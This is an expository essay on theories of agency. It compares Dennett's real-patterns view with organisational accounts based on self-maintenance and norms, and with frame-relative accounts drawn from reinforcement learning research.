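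Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if they are structures in the head that cause what we do. In his view, the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a language of thought. The patterns we notice in behaviour would then be like the noisy pictures, in which a tidy process produced the squares and random errors then obscured them.

Dennett replies that an untidy process can produce a tidy pattern. He made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots most densely around five points along the rows, so that the black faded into white. A program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, and gave all three the majority colour. The blurs gradually turned into bars with fairly sharp edges, though the program contained no rule about ten black dots and ten white ones. Birds' wings likewise conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing any statement of them. Evolution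 and learning might have shaped our brains to produce rational behaviour in a similar way.

Stephen Stich argued in 1988 that there is no room for mild realism. In his view, beliefs are real in Fodor's sense if the best theory of the brain includes them, or if we can reduce talk of beliefs to that theory. Otherwise there are no beliefs, however well we can predict what people do by talking about them. False theories often predict well. Astronomers who thought the sun went around the earth could still predict eclipses.

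But those astronomers were right that eclipses recur in regular cycles, even though they were wrong about what produces the cycles. Stich's argument therefore works only if attributing a belief to someone involves a claim about what in her brain produces her behaviour. In *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology*, Robinson (1995) finds no sufficient reason to think that everyday psychology makes such a claim, or that the claim is true.

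Dennett also maintains that beliefs have effects on his view. A restaurant sign offering a free lunch in English will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour. If we can change what people do by changing what they believe, he thinks we have found a cause. This is a better test than prediction alone, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but nobody can cause one by pushing the needle down. Yet changing the sign also changes people's brains, so a critic can say that the brain alone causes what they do. Robinson finds Dennett's brief discussion unsatisfying.

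Agency may require less than Fodor claims. An agent steers by its own activity, so something inside it must affect where it goes, but that something need not be a sentence.

### A table of conversations

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person without working anything out. Using the intentional stance, we could predict the machine about as well as we predict a person, so if predictive success were enough for having beliefs, the machine would have them.

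Nobody could build this machine. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10⁹⁰ possible 30-turn conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A defender of Dennett can say that a theory of patterns in our world needn't cover a machine too large to exist in it, but the machine's size doesn't explain why it would lack beliefs.

A better explanation is that the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote the conversations, just as the bullying in the film belongs to Heider. The film is like a table with only one entry, which plays no matter what the viewer does. This explanation seems right to me because of where the table's answers come from, not because the table is large or its answers are poor.

 

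But anyone who explains the difference this way accepts that agency depends on how a system comes to behave as it does, as well as on predictive success.

### Too many patterns

Other critics say that Dennett never settles which patterns are real. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, points out that we can divide any set of data into any pattern we like plus a remainder. For example, oceanographers find several patterns in measurements of sea level. One is a flattened sphere, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. Another is a series of broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Someone studying the flattened sphere treats the hills and valleys as noise.

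McAllister argues that neither compression nor successful prediction can separate real patterns from spurious ones. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise around it, which may be unrelated to the pattern's cause. Changing the surroundings could hide a pattern that has a real cause and make a spurious one compress the data better. He concludes that all patterns in data have an equal claim to be real. If so, calling agency a real pattern means very little, since the lectern's supposed wish to stay put would be real too. Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter of the book containing McAllister's essay but died before he could, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

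Dennett's definition is stricter than this suggests, because it excludes the many patterns that take at least as long to describe, together with their remainders, as the data do. It also isn't clearly a fault that noise can destroy a pattern, since the tide can wash away footprints even though somebody really walked there. McAllister wants to know which patterns reveal the causes of the data, whereas Dennett's definition covers only which patterns the data contain. In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) makes a related reply to critics who invent perverse patterns, arguing that a bare definition of a pattern isn't supposed to rule such examples in or out.

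To exclude the lectern, however, Dennett has to compare the intentional description with other short descriptions as well as with a full list of the data. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez base a criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. Such a measure could capture what is wrong with attributing beliefs to the lectern, because those beliefs don't shorten the description of its behavior once we know that heavy furniture stays where it is. Some mathematical tests for agents make a similar comparison.

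### How simple the interpretation is

*Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. Suppose a computer uses 64 groups of transistors to store a chess position, one for each square. Someone who knows the code for each piece can read off every position in every game. Now suppose someone claims a rock is playing chess. Its atoms are in a slightly different state each second, so he pairs the first state with the opening position, the second with the position after one move, and so on. His list grows with the game, and he has to know the moves before he can write it.

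By Millhouse's criterion, a system really has a pattern if a short program can interpret its physical states faithfully. A computer meets this criterion, but a rock does not. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates the danger of overinterpretation with a study that researchers designed as a warning to neuroscientists. They scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective.

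The length of a program depends on the language an observer chooses to write it in. That choice matters less as programs get longer, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

The criterion might also exclude Block's machine. To say what the machine believes partway through a conversation, we would need either a vast list of its entries or a program that could work out what a person who had said those things would believe. In the second case, the program would be doing the thinking that the machine doesn't do.

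A drawback of Millhouse's stricter realism is that it makes a person's beliefs less real if they are spread across her brain so that only a very long program could find them, however well they predict what she does. It is also unclear whether his criterion excludes the triangles. A short program could interpret their changing positions as pursuit and flight, but no program could find anything in the cardboard that corresponds to wanting to hurt someone. Whether the triangles count as agents therefore depends on which physical states we interpret, and defenders of frame-relative accounts think that agency always depends on such choices.

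### Patterns in what the senses receive

Dennett mostly took it for granted that people divide the world into things like cats, doors and selves. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, asks how they come to do so, and argues that perception is a way of finding real patterns. He measures a model by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. His example is the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he ignores the bits needed for the instruction to repeat and counts one bit per mistake.

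| Model | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| List all 16 digits | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The second model is the best of the three, but describing the string as 01101110 repeated twice is better, because it takes 8 bits and needs no correction. Dennett's definition implies that this pattern was in the digits even though it wasn't among the candidates.

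According to predictive processing, the brain makes a similar trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when it guesses what causes its sensations. We see a cat because a single cat explains why the paws, tail and body move together. We don't see an object made of the cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and some dust, because grouping them predicts nothing. Gładziejewski concludes that everyday objects are real patterns in the signals from our senses. We can't choose which patterns to find, since the signals determine which models compress them well.

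He accepts that a brain in a vat would find the same patterns if a computer fed it the same signals. A door in its virtual world would be as real, in this sense, as the door to your kitchen. This makes it harder to use his view to defend realism about agency. A film of a chase might send the same light to the eye as a chase outside the window, and the viewer's brain would compress both by assuming that there was a pursuer. She could tell them apart by going outside and getting in the way, because the signals would then differ. But if she were a brain in a vat and the computer responded to her movements too, this test would fail. She can establish only that her experience has the structure it would have if there were a pursuer.

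Gładziejewski also suggests that some of the patterns we perceive describe the world more than others do. Our perception of a baby's location mostly describes the baby, while our perception of its cuteness is closer to a projection of our own feelings. Attributions of agency could vary in the same way. Seeing that a cat is stalking a bird helps us predict where the cat will go if the bird hops sideways, so it is more like seeing where the baby is. Seeing the cat as cruel may be closer to a projection, like seeing the baby as cute.

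## Agency as a way a system is organised

Suppose an animator films a dot that traces the path a bacterium took toward a speck of sugar. During the film, we can predict the dot and the bacterium equally well by assuming that each wants food. Dennett would tell them apart by asking what each would do if someone moved the sugar. Defenders of organisational accounts instead hold that the bacterium is an agent because of its structure and the way it keeps itself going, and that its success in finding sugar is only a sign of its agency.

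### Two claims and four kinds of agent

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that treating them as if they were agents helps biologists understand how their behaviour evolved. A biologist might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste food on it. This captures why natural selection favoured the behaviour, even if the rat knows nothing of the kind. The claim that organisms are agents concerns what they do now, so it could be true of an organism assembled in a laboratory.

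Okasha also finds four concepts of an agent in use:

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw to a lever is doing something, but if a scientist moves the paw, the rat isn't. Hearts and cells are agents in this sense.
- An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. Even a thermostat does this.
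- A rational agent, the kind economists study, chooses so consistently that it behaves as if it were maximising something. If it picks seeds over leaves and leaves over bark, it also picks seeds over bark.
- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. People do this, and perhaps some other animals, but not bacteria.

Okasha thinks that people who call organisms agents mostly have something like the AI researchers' concept in mind. But that concept also covers thermostats and immune systems, so it doesn't capture what sets organisms apart. He suggests that it leaves out autonomy, which organisational accounts try to define.

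### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made the best-known attempt in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words like "action" and "goal" without explaining them. One AI textbook defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting, which excludes very little because almost anything can be viewed that way. Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description they expect everyone to accept, that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from it.

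The individuality condition requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this because the chemicals inside it make the membrane that holds them in. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, make up a workplace only because somebody works there. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some systems must draw their own boundaries, as the cell does. If an observer had to draw every boundary, a second observer would have to draw the first observer's, and so on without end. This resembles the argument that only an agent can project agency, and it has the same weakness, since an opponent can deny that an observer must be an individual in this sense.

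Barandiaran and colleagues call the next condition interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system must be a source of activity, not just something that outside forces push around. This is hard to pin down. It can't mean that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Nor can we always find the source by measuring what influences what. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write this as follows, in slightly different notation:

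dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some p in Q, during an interval T

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The top two equations treat the system and its environment alike, since each affects the other. The bottom equation adds an asymmetry, because the system's own state temporarily changes some of the conditions, *p*. Before the dive, the ground holds the woman up. Her leg muscles change that condition when they push her off, and gravity then pulls her down, though the same movement in the middle of a field would only produce a hop.

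Activity from within isn't enough for agency. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but they aren't something she does. They serve no goal of hers, so they can't succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a normativity condition, which requires the system to regulate what it does according to its own norms. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a cell can fail to repair itself. It breaks down unless it keeps rebuilding itself, so some events are good for it and others are bad, without an observer having to decide which.

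An agent must meet all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother meets only two, because it is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but its mother is the one acting. Barandiaran and colleagues also think that meeting all three conditions is enough to make something an agent, mainly because they find it hard to imagine a counterexample. This is a modest reason, since other people may be able to imagine one or may have different intuitions.

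### A bacterium, a thermostat, a storm and a triangle

Barandiaran and colleagues count a swimming bacterium as an agent. The table adds how their conditions seem to apply to three other systems.

| System | Individuality | Source of activity | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Hurricane | Partly | No | Doubtful |
| Triangle in the film | No | No | No |

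The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often if the concentration of sugar has been rising, so it gradually moves toward the source. In the equations, *p* would be its tumbling rate.

Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind a bacterium whose metabolism helps control its swimming. But in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its receptors respond to these chemicals whether or not they do it any good. We can still say that the bacterium has made a mistake, because its survival sets the standard. However, in this case the standard has no direct part in controlling how it swims, so this bacterium is a less clear case of a system that regulates itself by its own norms.

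A thermostat changes the conditions of its interaction with a room whenever it switches the heating on. But the thermostat doesn't make or repair its own parts, and the householder sets its goal of 20 degrees. If she changes the setting to 35, she may be very uncomfortable, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* likewise calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative, because designers determine them.

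A thermostat gets its goal from outside, but that can't be the only reason it isn't an agent, since people get many of their goals from parents and teachers. A girl who starts piano lessons because her father insists may later practise because she wants to play well. On the organisational account, a thermostat isn't an agent because its continued existence doesn't depend on the temperature it is set to maintain. This doesn't settle whether a more complicated machine could meet the account's conditions for agency.

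The hurricane is the hardest case. Water evaporates from a warm sea, condenses as it rises, and releases heat that draws in more moist air, so the storm helps keep itself going. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) contrasts hurricanes, which "just are", with living things, which have goals. A theory of agency has to explain this contrast. Self-maintenance alone doesn't explain it, because warm water seems to be good for a hurricane much as sugar is good for a bacterium.

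The hurricane has no way to change what it does when conditions get worse. The surrounding winds may carry it over land, where it dies out, and it churns up cold water from below, which weakens it. A bacterium swimming away from sugar, however, tumbles sooner, which gives it a chance to turn back. This suggests that regulation, more than self-maintenance, distinguishes the bacterium from the hurricane.

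The triangle meets none of the conditions. Heider and Simmel cut it out and moved it, and it had no influence over its own path. Organisational accounts therefore exclude it without appealing to how well viewers can predict its movements. One might still object, as defenders of frame-relative accounts do, that we must choose a frame before we can say where the bacterium ends or what is good for it.

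### What makes a goal the system's own

Other realists explain in different ways why a goal belongs to the system that pursues it.

In 2009 the philosopher Tyler Burge described what he called primitive agency, which requires neither beliefs nor perception. It consists of coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its own capacities and serves its functions, such as eating or escaping. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating its hair-like cilia, can have it. Digestion is also active and useful, but it doesn't count because the gut does it rather than the whole organism. For Burge, a goal is the organism's own if the organism as a whole pursues it and the function it serves is the organism's. The behaviour can then go well or badly by a standard the organism knows nothing about. On Okasha's reading, Burge means to exclude bacteria, which puts him at odds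 with Barandiaran and colleagues. They might disagree because it is hard to tell whether a single cell is acting as a whole or one of its mechanisms is simply responding to a chemical.

Fred Dretske set a higher standard in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to know how the meaning of a state inside an animal could make a difference to what the animal does. A soprano might shatter a glass by singing a word, but the word's meaning has nothing to do with the glass breaking. Dretske argued that learning can give meaning a role in behavior. A bird that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly may avoid similar butterflies afterwards. A brain state that indicates such a butterfly now makes the bird turn away, and it acquired this role through learning because of what it indicates. On this view, the bird has its own reason for turning away.

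The metal strip in an old thermostat also indicates something, since it bends as the room warms. But an engineer connected the strip to the switch because it bends this way, so the reason was the engineer's. Dretske treats inborn responses similarly. Natural selection explains why there are bacteria whose receptors control their swimming, but it didn't rewire any particular bacterium. Dretske's standard therefore excludes both the bacterium and a spider spinning its first web. He can accept this more easily than Burge could, because Dretske was explaining what it is to act for reasons. He thought bacteria and even machines can behave, and Okasha's concept of a minimal agent comes from Dretske's distinction between what a thing does and what happens to it.

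In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Henry Potter and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell try to show that a whole organism can be a cause in its own right. Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea by noting that we would say you made your coffee this morning, not that your atoms or genes did. Potter and Mitchell list eight features that such a system has to some degree. It keeps itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings, persists over time, starts activity from within, and works as an integrated whole. Its low-level physics doesn't fix what happens next, and many different arrangements of its parts could produce the same higher-level state. It also has a history that shaped it, and norms that apply to it as a whole. On this account, a goal belongs to the organism because past success and failure have shaped the organism to act in ways that help it persist.

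The requirement that physics leave the outcome open is the hardest to justify. Random events in a woman's brain wouldn't give her more control over whether she makes coffee. Potter and Mitchell think the openness allows the organisation of the whole system to settle what happens. But the organisation can matter even if physics leaves nothing open. Dennett's stockbroker would have bought the same shares with his other hand, and the Martians could discover this in a world where every particle followed a fixed path.

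### Mechanisms and goals

Fulda thinks a scientific account of agency must specify what physical conditions make something an agent, without using words like "goal". It must also show that goals explain something a description of the mechanism leaves out.

Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had turned left or run straight on, the cheetah would have done the same. An amoeba hunts other single-celled creatures by following chemicals and engulfing what it finds. The mechanisms have little in common, but both hunters do what catching their prey requires in the circumstances. Fulda says we can test an explanation in terms of goals by experiment, changing either the goal or the circumstances while keeping the other the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as it should.

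Fulda compares two kinds of realist theory. On constitutive accounts, such as that of Barandiaran and colleagues, agency depends on an organisation in which each part helps to maintain the others. He thinks this explains how agency is physically possible but leaves goals with nothing to explain, since the parts and their interactions already account for what happens. On dynamical accounts, such as that of the philosopher Denis Walsh, an agent is a system that keeps reaching its goal despite disturbances, if necessary by a different route. This gives goals a role in explanation but doesn't say what inside the system makes such behaviour possible. Fulda proposes using the dynamical account to say what agency is and the constitutive account to say how organisms physically achieve it.

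A guided missile also reaches its target despite disturbances and changes course when the target moves. Fulda excludes it because its goals come from its designers, but we can't tell that from its flight path. So the dynamical account seems unable to pick out agents without facts about a system's organisation or origin.

Desmond and Huneman would question whether either approach finds agency in the world. They separate the question of whether agency is a real part of nature from the question of whether biologists can replace explanations that mention it. People who answer no to the first question usually answer yes to the second, since they treat talk of goals as shorthand. Realists such as Walsh answer yes to the first and no to the second. Desmond and Huneman defend the Kantian view that agency is not a real part of nature, but that biologists cannot replace explanations that mention it.

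Yet they define an agent without mentioning an observer. In their view, an agent's purpose is some state of the system, and the agent responds to changes in its environment to achieve that state as fully as it can. The system must also be a cause of its own success. This requirement excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It also excludes convection cells, the regular patterns of flow that form when a liquid is heated from below. They admit that researchers disagree about what counts as causing one's own success, since some have argued that self-propelling oil droplets are agents.

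If a bacterium satisfies Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, it is hard to see what Kantians can still deny. They could say that the bacterium merely moves and that we supply the purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that the bacterium's need to keep rebuilding itself determines its purpose. The Kantian view and the organisational account disagree mainly about where this purpose comes from.

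### A concept without a research programme

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) make a more practical complaint, mainly against the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, who attribute agency to all organisms. In 2022 Sultan and her co-authors defined agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They argued that this idea fills gaps in gene-centred explanations of how organisms develop and how new traits arise.

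DiFrisco and Gawne think an organism can be goal-directed either because natural selection adapted it to achieve certain outcomes or because it has a mental representation of a goal, as people and perhaps some other animals do. They see no third kind of goal-directedness for "biological agency" to explain. They give the example of a healing wound. Saying that an animal heals because it has the goal of healing doesn't explain why some wounds fail to heal. Biologists can explain that by studying the chemical signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells.

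They also doubt that anyone could test whether an organism as a whole causes its own behaviour. To find out whether something is a cause, experimenters change it and see what else changes. They can block a protein or warm a cell, but they can't change the whole organism while leaving its parts alone. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose, for example, it switches to digesting lactose if there is any. Two molecules that respond to the sugars turn on the relevant genes, and some lifeless chemical reactions also switch between stable states, so we don't have to call the bacterium's switch a choice.

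In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball says that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake agency, which needs explaining, for a rival explanation. Photosynthesis is real even though we can describe it as a series of molecular reactions, and he thinks agency is likewise real even though it arises from mechanisms. He also says that natural selection doesn't explain as much as they claim. It explains why hares run from foxes, but not whether a particular hare will turn left, which depends on the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is. Similarly, knowing that hunger is an adaptation doesn't tell us how hunger works.

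DiFrisco and Gawne cite the moving-triangles film as evidence that people see purposes where there are none. Ball answers, much as De Cruz does, that viewers detect real agency and are wrong only about where it is. He adds that if tiny particles moved like the triangles without an animator, we would expect them to be able to sense one another and adjust their movements.

Neither side has much direct evidence. DiFrisco and Gawne's examples show that biologists have made progress on particular problems without mentioning agency, but none of them is a case in which researchers derived a prediction from agency and found it to be false. Ball relies mostly on analogies. Biologists can measure the oxygen that a leaf gives off in photosynthesis and trace the reactions that produce it, but there is no agreed way to measure agency. Ball describes a theory of agency as still to be worked out. Potter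 told Quanta Magazine that the main way to turn agency into a scientific concept would be to develop measures of its different dimensions.

*Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, may respond to irritation by bending away, reversing the beating of its cilia, contracting, or letting go of its support and swimming off. Fulda cites a 2019 study which found that the order of these responses isn't random. DiFrisco and Gawne could attribute this to evolved feedback mechanisms, and Ball would agree that such mechanisms exist. The study would favour the agency perspective only if assuming that *Stentor* is trying to escape led researchers to predict a new response they wouldn't otherwise have looked for.

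DiFrisco and Gawne seem to be right that the concept of agency hasn't yet proved useful in experimental research. But organisms could still be agents, just as gold was an element before chemists had any use for the concept of an element. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms tend toward some outcomes and away from others, and use feedback to do so. This is most of what agency means in the sense of steering toward a goal by one's own activity.

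Theorists who explain goals by natural selection disagree with organisational theorists about where goals come from. If chemists built an exact copy of a bacterium from simple ingredients, it would swim toward sugar and starve without it, but it would have no ancestors, so natural selection couldn't have given it any goals. If goal-directedness in bacteria is just adaptation, the copy isn't goal-directed. On the organisational account, it has the same goals as the original because it needs the same things. The organisational account seems more plausible, since we could learn everything about how the two cells work and what would kill them without finding out which one had ancestors.

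### Whether an agent must maintain itself

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use self-maintenance to test whether something is a candidate for having goals. They ask whether it could survive and reproduce for a time if we put it down at random in its normal environment. Most organisms could, and so could a honeybee hive. A heart couldn't, because a surgeon would have to connect it to the right blood vessels. Biologists can still say that the heart is for pumping blood, but Bourrat and Barron regard this as useful shorthand.

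Whether something passes the test sometimes depends on which environment we choose. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in the genome. Some carry the instructions for the proteins they need, so they pass inside a cell. Others pass only in an environment where their neighbours supply the proteins. Bourrat and Barron admit that choosing the environment is partly arbitrary, and they don't claim that everything that passes really has goals.

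The test also seems to exclude some things that steer very well. A neutrophil, a white blood cell that hunts bacteria, can't divide and usually dies within days. Its hunting protects the body more than the cell. Yet the neutrophil itself senses when a bacterium changes direction and turns in response, which seems to count against calling the body the agent and the neutrophil merely a part of it.

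Whole animals may also pursue goals at the expense of their own survival. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the antechinus, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. Males kept away from females lived longer. An antechinus looking for a mate is as clearly an agent as one looking for food, so an agent's goals don't have to help it survive.

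Barandiaran and colleagues allow for goals that have little to do with survival. They say that norms can come from self-sustaining psychological and cultural ways of life, as well as from the body's needs. A habit of running every morning can sustain itself, because each run makes the next one easier and a missed run feels wrong. But an addiction to cigarettes also sustains itself, and a smoker who longs to quit may think of the craving as something that happens to her. Self-maintenance doesn't explain why running is the runner's own goal but smoking isn't the smoker's.

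Self-maintenance may simply be how life acquired agency. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from protocells, the simple, self-maintaining precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. A protocell that fell apart whenever conditions changed would have left fewer descendants than one that could adjust. This would explain why the first agents were living things, but it wouldn't show that every agent must be alive, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping even though flight began with flapping insects.

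If a machine fed a cat through a tube and replaced its cells as they wore out, the cat would no longer have to do anything to stay alive. It could still like tuna, and go around through the garden if someone shut the kitchen door. It would be strange to say that the cat stopped being an agent when the machine was switched on. A defender of the organisational account might say that the cat wants tuna because its ancestors needed food, or because it learned as a kitten that tuna was good to eat. Both replies explain the cat's goal by its history, so neither requires the cat to be maintaining itself now.

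## Whether agency depends on a frame of description

On frame-relative accounts, the answer to every question about agency depends on a frame, meaning a choice of boundary, variables, goal and standard of adaptation. Whether a cat on life support maintains itself, for example, depends on what we count as part of the cat. If the cat ends at its fur, a machine is keeping it alive. If it includes the feeding tube and the supply of new cells, it maintains itself much as other cats do.

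### Four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of description. They study reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency but treat having a goal and adapting as separate conditions, which gives four conditions in total. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice.

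One example of a boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who imagined a person holding a stick. If she uses it to feel her way across a dark room, the stick seems to be part of what does the sensing. If she carries it under her arm, it is another object in the room. We could reasonably draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A wall hit by a wrecking ball moves, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flapping its wings starts the movement itself. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar idea precise by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. To apply this definition, an analyst has to choose which variables to include in a causal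 model, a diagram of what affects what. If she includes only the wind and the bird's position, the bird may look no different from a leaf. Abel and colleagues conclude that one choice of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none.

Goals are even easier to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "its goal is 20 degrees", and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Reinforcement learning researchers face an exact version of this problem when they try to infer from a system's behaviour which rewards it is maximising. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so a reward of zero fits all possible behaviour. Researchers therefore need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

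Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position adapts if adapting means choosing moves based on the position, but not if it means changing the rule it uses to choose them.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and do not prove it formally or define a frame mathematically. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for preferring frames that predict or explain more.

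Some of their supporting claims are weaker than the conclusion might suggest. For example, they claim that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different answers about the source of an action. This doesn't show that plausible frames disagree about everything. Whether a man is tall depends on whom we compare him with, but a man of 2.2 metres is tall by any standard people use for adult men. Similarly, a hunting cat might be an agent in every plausible frame even if a thermostat is an agent in only some.

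### The comparison with velocity

Something can depend on a frame and still be real. If a passenger walks toward the front of a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, she might move at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Observers don't project this motion onto her, because once we choose a frame, her velocity is the same whatever anyone believes about it.

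Agency can pass this test too. Once we fix a boundary, a set of variables, a goal and a standard of adaptation, whether a thermostat is an agent no longer depends on how it looks to anyone. But the test is too easy to pass. If we stipulate that everything blue is an agent, then a sapphire is an agent under that rule, whoever is observing it, and we have learned nothing about agency.

Velocity has more going for it. At everyday speeds, a simple formula converts velocities from one frame to another:

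v′ = v − u

Here *v* is the passenger's velocity relative to the ground, *u* is the train's, and *v′* is her velocity relative to the train. Other facts are the same in both frames, including how fast two passengers approach each other and whether they collide. In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, an online forum post about research on agents, the writer points out that Einstein seems to have started from something that stays the same across frames, the speed of light, when he developed special relativity.

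Nobody has found a precise feature of agency that stays the same in every frame, but a good candidate is how a system would respond if its circumstances changed. Suppose a rock and a cat are both going down a hill. In a frame where the goal is to reach the bottom, and rolling around a bump counts as adapting, the rock might qualify as an agent while a cat that stops to watch a bird might not. A strange enough frame can therefore reverse the usual judgment about which one is an agent, but it can't change how they would respond to a fence across the slope. The fence would stop the rock, while a cat that wanted its dinner at the bottom would look for a way around.

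*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) similarly treats the behaviour of a system and its surroundings as physical and testable, but holds that the observer attributes norms and beliefs to the system, and that another observer might attribute different ones. This doesn't make every attribution equally good. The paper suggests that when a biologist attributes a goal to an organism, the goal may stand in for a hypothesis about how the organism evolved, and that hypothesis can be wrong.

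In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), the computer scientist Nan Jiang studied what happens when we move the boundary between a learning program and its environment. Jiang begins with programs that play video games from a reduced copy of the screen. We can treat the step that reduces the picture as part of the program or part of its environment.

Whether a program's predictions are right can depend on where we draw the line between the program and its environment, as a simplified version of Jiang's main example shows. Suppose a program is shown one of two equally common pictures. A reward of 1 always follows picture A, and no reward follows picture B. Blurring makes the pictures look identical, so the program predicts a reward of 0.5 each time. If the blurring is part of the program, the right predictions were 1 for A and 0 for B, so the program is always wrong.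 If the blurring is part of the environment, there is only one picture, and a reward follows it half the time, so 0.5 is exactly right.

A standard formula guarantees that the program will earn at least 0.5 on average under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, even though no reward is below zero. The program does the same thing and earns 0.5 under both descriptions, but whether it is making a mistake depends on where one draws the boundary. Jiang develops a way to analyse such programs that gives the same guarantee for any choice of boundary.

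### Moving between frames

Two frames can give different numbers of agents without either being wrong. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a kind of learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will earn and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only for accurate predictions and the actor only for high ones, so neither aims for the reward itself, but the two together seem to aim for it.

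For a simple version that makes one decision, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that describing the pair as a single agent maximising the reward gives the same predictions as the detailed description, including predictions about what would happen if someone changed part of the system. The two descriptions contain different agents with different goals, but a definite set of rules translates one into the other. This is the closest thing in this debate to the formula for velocity, though it works only for descriptions that meet strict conditions.

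Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution their country would produce. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They compared their errors with those of a forecast that ignored the changes.

| How each country decided | Change in prediction error |
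|---|---|
| Voters paid for the costs their votes imposed on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote won | 88.6% lower |
| A random citizen decided | 9.3% higher |

The frame may have failed in the last row partly because a lottery is hard to learn to predict. But the researchers used the same frame each time, so the difference in its success came from how the countries made decisions.

Agency differs from velocity in a way that favours realism, because some frames for agency predict what a system will do much better than others. The laws of motion, by contrast, work as well on a smoothly moving train as on the ground, so neither frame is better.

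### Whether the choices are arbitrary

Abel and colleagues show that we have to make choices before we can identify an agent, but a choice can be necessary without being arbitrary. A doctor must choose where to put a thermometer, but if she wants to know whether a child has a fever, the child's mouth is a better choice than the pillow. To show that the choices involved in identifying an agent are arbitrary, Abel and colleagues would also need to show that nothing about the system favours one over another.

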